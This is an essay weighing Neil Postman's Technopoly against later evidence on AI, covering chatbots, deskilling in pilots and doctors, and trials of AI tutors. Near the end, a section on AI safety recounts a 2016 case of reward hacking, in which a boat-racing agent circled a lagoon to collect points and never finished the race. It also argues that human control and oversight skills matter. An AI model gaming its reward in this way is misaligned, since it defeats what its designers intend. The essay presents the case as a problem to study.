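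Polls have a similar effect on opinion. In the spring of 1990, Postman attended a retreat where 23 Democratic congressmen discussed the country's future. Eight of their ten consultants were pollsters, and not one congressman asked how the pollsters had worded their questions (pp. 133–134). He argued that people form opinions by learning and arguing, and that an opinion is not an object a pollster can extract from them. A yes or no records none of that process. Polls also seldom report what the respondents know. He imagined one in which 72 percent wanted to end aid to Nicaragua, and 28 percent of those thought it was in central Asia (p. 135). This is a strong objection to making policy by poll, but the problem it describes is ignorance, which is hard to blame on too much information alone.

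"Scientism" is Postman's term for three connected beliefs: that the methods of natural science can explain human behavior, that the results can show how to organize society, and that faith in science can give life meaning and moral direction (p. 147). The third concerned him most. President Reagan had said that he personally thought abortion was wrong, but that science must determine when a fetus enters life. Postman replied that science can establish when a heart begins to beat, but has no special authority to define a person (p. 162).

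That is a sound distinction, but he went on to deny that social research is science at all, because almost no experiment could show its theories to be false (p. 150). His own example suggests otherwise. Stanley Milgram's experimenters told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, and about 65 percent complied to a dangerous degree. Postman dismissed the finding as something everybody's aunt and uncle already knew. But he also reports that the psychiatrists Milgram asked beforehand expected far fewer people to obey (pp. 151–152). The experiment showed they were wrong, which a novel about obedience could not have done.

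### The loving resistance fighter

Postman advised individuals to become "loving resistance fighters" (p. 182). By "loving" he meant attached to the stories and symbols that had once made the United States the hope of the world. He recalled that Chinese students had built a model of the Statue of Liberty in Tiananmen Square. By "resistance" he meant mostly habits of mind. Resisters ignore a poll unless they know what the questions were and why someone asked them. They do not make efficiency the chief goal of human relations, or confuse precision with truth. They take religion and old people seriously (pp. 183–184).

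They also try to keep seeing every technology as slightly strange. Postman (1998) gave the reason more clearly in *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, a talk to church leaders in Denver. He said that a technology becomes "mythic" when people see it as part of the natural order, and that it then controls more of their lives than is good for them.

Postman's proposal for the culture as a whole was a new school curriculum whose theme would be humanity's long effort to understand the world. Every subject would include its own history, so biology students would learn what people once thought they knew about living things. History teachers would compare rival accounts of the past and ask what each was for. Every school would teach the philosophy of science and semantics, the study of how language makes meaning. Students would also take the history of technology and comparative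 religion, and spend much more time on classical than popular art (pp. 187–199).

Postman's curriculum is attractive but a weak remedy, because it depends on schools, which he had already listed among the institutions that information glut had damaged. He gave laws and political movements only a few lines, then quoted the historian Lawrence Cremin's remark that when Americans need a revolution, they get a new curriculum (p. 185). He had "no illusion" that his own curriculum would stop technopoly (p. 199).

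### Is calculation the problem?

Postman did not want to undo technocracy. He credited it with spreading public education and literacy, laying the foundation for labor unions, and bringing political and religious freedom to many people. It created slums, but people also learned from it to see slums as an evil they could remove (pp. 44–45). Measurement and expertise contributed to much of this, so critics of technocratic thinking have to explain where these stop being useful.

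The objection that calculation gives worse answers than experienced judgment is often wrong. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed many studies that compared experts with statistical rules in predicting human health and behavior. The rules generally matched or beat the experts. This counts heavily against Postman's complaint that modern medicine values a doctor's insight and experience below a machine's calculations (p. 103), at least where the task is prediction. Postman himself relies on calculation to show that American surgeons operate too often. He cites an estimate, which a surgeon could hardly reach from experience alone, that an operation to clear blocked arteries may kill more people than it saves among some patients (p. 104).

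But Postman's better arguments are about what people choose to measure, and why. He describes a $1,500 device called HAGOTH, which measured stress in the voice of someone on the telephone and showed green lights for truth and red for lies (pp. 92–93). Even a more accurate stress meter would not detect lies, since honest people can be nervous. Similarly, teachers who say that computers make learning more efficient have not explained what the learning is for (p. 171). He states the point most directly in his chapter on invisible technologies, where he says his argument is with "the triumph of technique", not with technique itself (p. 142).

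For example, a statistical rule may predict better than a parole board which prisoners the police will arrest again. However accurate the rule is, people must still decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison and whether arrests are the right thing to predict. Officials who use the score to avoid responsibility for those decisions are doing what Postman feared.

However, a board that relies on experience has to answer the same questions, and may never say how it did. The designers of a rule must at least write down what it predicts and how much each fact counts. Postman wanted people to make their techniques visible so they could control them (p. 143). A published formula can serve that purpose better than an expert's intuition.

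### Nostalgia and economic power

In a 1995 review of *Technopoly* for a computing journal, Paul De Palma called its argument good "if not entirely sufficient". Other critics doubted Postman's account of what technology had destroyed. In *Living in a Technological Culture* (1995), the philosophers Mary Tiles and Hans Oberdiek argued that pessimists like him assume people find fulfillment in art, religion and personal relationships. Optimists find it in using reason to serve human ends, so they welcome changes that he regards as losses. Postman's best reply is that people in a technopoly can hardly have this argument, because efficiency has become the only value they don't need to defend.

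The charge of nostalgia is harder to answer. Postman wrote warmly of the comfort medieval priests could give by explaining a death or an accident (p. 59). He also acknowledged that most people in that world were poor and powerless peasants, and that their descendants would probably not have traded places with them (pp. 38–39). This is a fair defense of his pages on the Middle Ages, but he was less careful about nineteenth-century America. He read Huck and Jim's journey on the raft as a celebration of "pretechnological man" (p. 47), although Jim is escaping slavery, one of the traditions of that society.

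In a 1992 review for *The New Republic*, Alexander Star objected that Postman had neglected how people develop, adapt and regulate technology. Much of *Technopoly* is open to this criticism. Postman says, for example, that advertisers trivialize religious and national symbols because the culture adores technology, and he explicitly rejects corporate greed as the reason (p. 165).

In Postman's defense, he often asked who gains from a technology. He noted that computers had strengthened armies, banks and tax agencies while doing little for steelworkers or bricklayers (p. 10). He told the German conference, which IBM had sponsored, that most of its speakers were among the winners. In Denver, he added that winners always try to persuade the losers that they have won too.

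But he seldom let such facts change his explanation. American doctors performed six times as many heart bypass operations per person as English doctors, although life expectancy was the same in both countries (p. 94). Postman attributed this to the American character, a long run of inventions and a culture reorganized around them. He also mentions that insurers paid American doctors for what they did rather than for the time they spent with patients, so they earned more from a brain scan for a headache than from a conversation (p. 102). England had the same inventions, so the way Americans paid their doctors may explain much of what he blamed on technology.

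## What does media ecology say about AI, and how well does it hold up?

Postman wrote about AI in the seventh chapter of *Technopoly* (pp. 107–122), thirty years before chatbots became common. He made claims about computers, chiefly that they can never understand or feel, and about what people come to believe when they live with machines that seem to think. He did not distinguish between the two, but progress in AI has weakened his claims about computers and had little effect on his claims about people.

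### What machines are

Postman began with ELIZA, a chatbot that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released in 1966. ELIZA turned words from a user's message into a question, like a psychotherapist who mostly repeats what patients say. Postman reported that some users refused to believe they were talking to a machine, and concluded that Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence was easy to meet (p. 110).

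The story doesn't show that, because in the test Turing proposed in 1950 a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person, and ELIZA's users were not trying to do so. In a 2026 essay on *Technopoly*, excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily in *The clearest way to see through a culture*, the journalist Matt Pearce writes that Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. She knew it was a program and still wanted privacy, which is evidence of people's readiness to confide rather than of machine intelligence.

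Postman's next example was John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. When the philosopher John Searle asked what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy named three: it's too hot in here, it's too cold, and it's just right (p. 111). Postman objected that this reduces belief to behavior and treats simulating an idea as the same thing as having it (p. 112). Searle had argued this point in 1980, with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols and understands none of it. Postman asserted the conclusion without giving the argument. He also left out McCarthy's reason for discussing thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy used them as a simple case and said that talk of beliefs is most useful for systems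 whose inner structure people know very incompletely, which describes modern language models rather well.

AI systems now write working software, converse about almost any subject and prove major theorems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He had help from AI, as Sloan (2026) notes in *The human voice*. Two of Postman's views are therefore out of date: his description of the computer as "almost all process", a way of moving information with little substance of its own (p. 118), and his worry, borrowed from the astronomer Bernard Lovell, that computers were stifling scientific discovery (pp. 120–121).

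Whether the proof refutes Postman's claim that machines cannot understand depends on what "understand" means. If it means using ideas correctly in situations nobody has met before, AI understands a great deal. But Postman counted feelings, experiences and sensations as part of meaning (pp. 112–113), and a proof is no evidence that a machine has or lacks those. His claim survives under that definition, but it no longer sets any limit on what machines can do.

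### What people come to believe

Postman's better argument is about the metaphor of humans as machines. He argued that people first notice that humans resemble machines in some ways, then think of humans as little more than machines, and finally treat machines as human (p. 112). Computers encourage this, he thought, by making people seem like "information processors" (p. 111). As evidence he cited people's talk of "programming" themselves, and newspaper reports of infection, quarantine and vaccines after a self-copying program clogged about six thousand computers in November 1988 (pp. 113–114). These phrases show that the metaphor was popular, but not that it made anyone think less of human beings.

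Postman had a stronger case on responsibility. When "We use the computer to calculate" becomes "The computer calculates", a bank teller can explain that the computers are down as if nobody at the bank were responsible. Postman called this an "agentic shift", borrowing the term from Stanley Milgram, whose obedience experiments he had otherwise dismissed (p. 114). Air Canada attempted a similar shift in a case decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024. Its website chatbot had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. The case shows that the temptation Postman described is real, but also that institutions can resist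 it.

Postman fell into the same habit. Within a few pages of his complaint about grammar, he wrote that the computer "claims sovereignty" over human experience (p. 111) and that it "argues" for technical solutions to serious problems (p. 119). Companies, officials and salesmen had argued for those solutions. His sentences leave these people out, as the bank teller's sentence does.

The attachment that Weizenbaum noticed has also become much more common. The science writer James Gleick describes in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking with the chatbot Claude in 2026 and showed it a novel he was writing. Its response moved him to tell it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Dawkins reacted this way despite knowing the philosophical literature on consciousness. He could conceivably be right, since nobody has a reliable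 test for consciousness in software. But sensitive conversation is poor evidence for it, because the developers trained the system on vast amounts of human writing, probably including the philosophy papers Dawkins had in mind.

### Can a society refuse?

Postman used "technopoly" for a culture in which the alternatives to technology have become invisible. The computer scientist Cal Newport brought the term back into wide circulation with *It's Time to Dismantle the Technopoly* (The New Yorker, December 2023). Seven years earlier, Newport had advised readers of *The New York Times* to quit social media. The newspaper published a rebuttal, which was unusual, and a radio program surprised him with two guests who had come to refute him. He thought Postman's idea explained the reaction, because people in a technopoly do not seriously consider giving up a popular tool.

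By 2023 Newport believed this was changing. The Writers Guild of America had won limits on the use of AI in television writing, and the US Surgeon General had suggested that parents band together to keep children off social media. Newport called the new attitude "techno-selectionism," in which people encourage experiments, keep the inventions that help and reject those that do net harm. He admitted that selection can go wrong, as with vaccine hesitancy. His approach also requires much of the measurement that Postman distrusted, because people have to compare outcomes to identify net harm.

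In *Standing Up to Technology*, a post about the essay, Newport wrote that the age of technopoly seemed to be ending. The politics of 2026 support him. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) endorses *Politico*'s account of the November midterm elections, in which safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates united against AI companies and their data centers. Opposition that can organize in a national election is hardly invisible, so the United States no longer fits Postman's definition of technopoly very well, if it ever did.

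After reading Pearce's essay, the critic Rob Horning reposted an older one of his own, *The postman always rings twice*. In it, he blames Postman for a fatalism that makes such opposition look pointless. Postman wrote in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* that Americans would not shut down any part of their technological apparatus. Horning argues that if people always choose comfort over effort, resistance becomes a struggle with oneself, and nobody asks who profits or which rules might restrain them. He wants citizens to set the limits of technology together, through politics.

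Pearce reads Postman more sympathetically, as a "technoconservative" who wanted to preserve humanism and a shared sense of history. He thinks Postman matters now mainly because media are changing so quickly. The open web, social media, short videos and chatbots all arrived within about three decades, far less time than Europe had to adapt to print. Universities are trying to adopt AI while their students use it to cheat or boo it at graduation. Religious writers also draw on media ecology. Mere Orthodoxy's *how ai calculators become our companions* calls Psalm 115, on idols, a forerunner of the field and predicts that people will notice the harms of chatbots only after years of mass use.

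Paul Levinson, who helped found the Media Ecology Association, is much more hopeful. On the podcast The Human Voice (2025), he discussed "remedial media", technologies that solve problems created by earlier ones, as a window shade restores the privacy a window takes away. He applied the idea to deepfakes and algorithmic bias. He has also argued since 1996 that people suffer from a lack of tools to organize information, not from too much of it, which contradicts Postman's account of information glut. His optimism is useful as a prediction that people can often repair a bad technology, but not as a guide to who will pay for the repair or how long it will take.

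Fallon (2025) directly opposes Levinson's view in the association's own journal. *Neil Postman on AI and education* imagines a speech Postman might have given that year, warning that AI cannot cultivate judgment or moral understanding, and that schools which use it for efficiency will sacrifice intellectual struggle. Part of this is a view about what education is for, but experiments could test the claim about struggle.

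### Does a skill weaken when a machine takes it over?

*Technopoly* opens with a story from Plato. The god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory, and Thamus replies that people who rely on it will become forgetful and seem wise without being so. Postman thought Thamus was right about memory but wrong to see only the harm in writing (pp. 3–5). Later in the book, he applied the warning to computers. He cited aviation officials who feared that automation left pilots less able to handle emergencies, and he claimed that doctors who relied entirely on machinery had lost skill in diagnosis (pp. 121–122). He gave no measurements for either group, but researchers have since made some.

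For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, although they seldom practiced. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognizing failed instruments.

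The evidence on doctors comes from four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics adopted it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before and 22.4 percent in the three months after. These were experienced doctors, and the fall is large for so short a time. But the study did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of it.

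*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a January 2026 paper by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports an experiment on learning a new skill. They gave 52 programmers tasks using an unfamiliar software library and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A better model would probably save more time, but it would also give users less reason to work anything out themselves.

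Postman's claim is broadly right, but it needs narrowing. People lose or never acquire the particular skills they don't practice, and these may not be the ones an observer would guess. Not every loss is worth preventing. Few people need to multiply large numbers in their heads, but doctors need to be able to examine a patient when their AI system fails.

### An AI tutor and Postman's questions

In *Building a Bridge to the 18th Century* (1999), Postman proposed six questions to ask about any new technology. What problem does it solve? Whose problem is it? Which people and institutions might the solution harm most? What new problems might it create? Who might gain economic and political power from it? How is it changing language, and what do people gain and lose by the change?

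AI tutors address a real problem that students have, which is that a teacher with thirty of them cannot help each one as soon as they get stuck. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested an AI tutor on 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one week, half the students studied a topic at home with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4, while the others studied it in a class based on group problem-solving. The next week they swapped. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the median student spent 49 minutes on the lesson, compared with 60 in class.

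This is an impressive result, since the tutor was compared with a good form of teaching. However, the students took the test right after each lesson, so the result doesn't show what they remembered months later. They also worked at their own pace with the tutor but not in class, which may explain part of the gain.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found both harm and a way to avoid it. In the fall of 2023, they randomly assigned whole classes at a Turkish high school, nearly a thousand students in all, to one of three ways of practicing mathematics. Some classes had only their books and notes, others had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, and the rest had a tutor running on the same model. The tutor was instructed to give hints instead of answers, and teachers supplied it with solutions and common mistakes.

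During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent better than those with books, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent better. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had practiced with the plain chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had used books, while those who had used the tutor did about the same as the book group. Many users of the plain chatbot had asked it for the answers. They did not think they had learned less, so the study offers measured evidence of something close to the unawareness that McLuhan called numbness.

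The result also challenges the idea that a technology's form determines its effects. Both groups used the same model but had opposite experiences because of decisions that researchers and teachers had made about it. A media ecologist could reasonably answer that the plain chatbot and the tutor are different media, but this concedes Raymond Williams's point that a medium depends on who builds and pays for it. The tutor is also a good example of Levinson's remedial media, although the remedy came largely from teachers' work.

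GPT-4 is now more than three years old. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, and current models would rarely get them wrong. Greater accuracy should reduce the harm from bad explanations, but it also makes copying more rewarding. Newer trials have mostly tested supervised tutors. In late 2025, Google and the education company Eedi reported a trial with 165 students in British secondary schools, where human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM model drafted. Students tutored this way solved 66.2 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those with a human tutor alone. The difference is small, and it is weak evidence about how students learn when they use a chatbot unsupervised.

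None of these trials answers Postman's question about power. The tutors ran on models that OpenAI and Google control, and a school that depends on such a tutor has to accept the company's prices and changes. If the school also employs fewer teachers because it has the tutor, it may lose the people who can make the tutor work. Postman's question about language applies to the word "performance". The Turkish students' performance rose in practice but fell on the exam, so a company selling a chatbot could truthfully advertise better performance by citing the practice scores.

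The trials also don't measure the effect that media ecologists care about most. Harvey Kushner treats AI as an environment in McLuhan's sense, not just a tool. Mishra and Heath (2024) argue that television changed schools without needing to enter the classroom, because it changed the world around them, and that generative AI will turn people into "artificial-intelligence-people". In *Digital Future in the Rearview Mirror* (2024), Andrey Mir makes a broader claim, that digital media are reviving the mental habits of oral cultures. A trial can't test such claims, because students in the control group live in the same media environment as everyone else. Television reached some towns years before others, so economists could compare towns with and without it. That comparison is harder for ChatGPT, which became available in most of the world at once. Italy lost access after its regulator objected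 in 2023, but only for about four weeks.

### The AI-safety question

Researchers in AI safety mostly ask whether an AI system will do what people intend and whether people can stop it if it doesn't, while media ecologists ask what happens to a culture when the system works. For example, users of the plain chatbot in Turkey learned less even though it did what they asked.

Some critics who are closer to media ecology regard the safety question as a distraction. Jarvis says that AI leaders use the word "safety" differently from the public in order to confuse debate. Horning uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as warnings, and thinks fears of rogue AI draw attention away from biased data and automated decisions. These suspicions about motives are fair, but a danger that is useful to a company can still be real. Norbert Wiener, the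 mathematician whose warnings about computers Postman cites with approval, was already worried in 1960, when he wrote that with a machine too fast to interrupt, people must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

AI safety research can also challenge a premise of *Technopoly*. Postman wrote that once a culture admits a technology, "it plays out its hand; it does what it is designed to do" (p. 7). That is roughly true of clocks, but engineers do not design a modern AI system's behavior in the same way. They reward the system for certain results during training, and it may learn to get the reward in ways they did not want. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to collect points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, and it never finished the race.

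The best reply from the safety side is that people can fix the problems AI causes only while they remain in control of it. Schools can change a tutor that gives away answers, and courts can make an airline pay for its chatbot's mistakes. If people lost control of a much more capable AI, they might not get to decide what sort of culture to have. Even someone who shares all of Postman's worries about culture therefore has good reason to treat control as urgent.

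But control also depends on people who can tell when a system has gone wrong. The pilots in Casner's simulator could still fly by hand, but they had trouble recognizing failed instruments. If programmers and doctors lose that judgment by relying on AI, they will be worse at supervising it, so the critics' question about skills is partly about safety.
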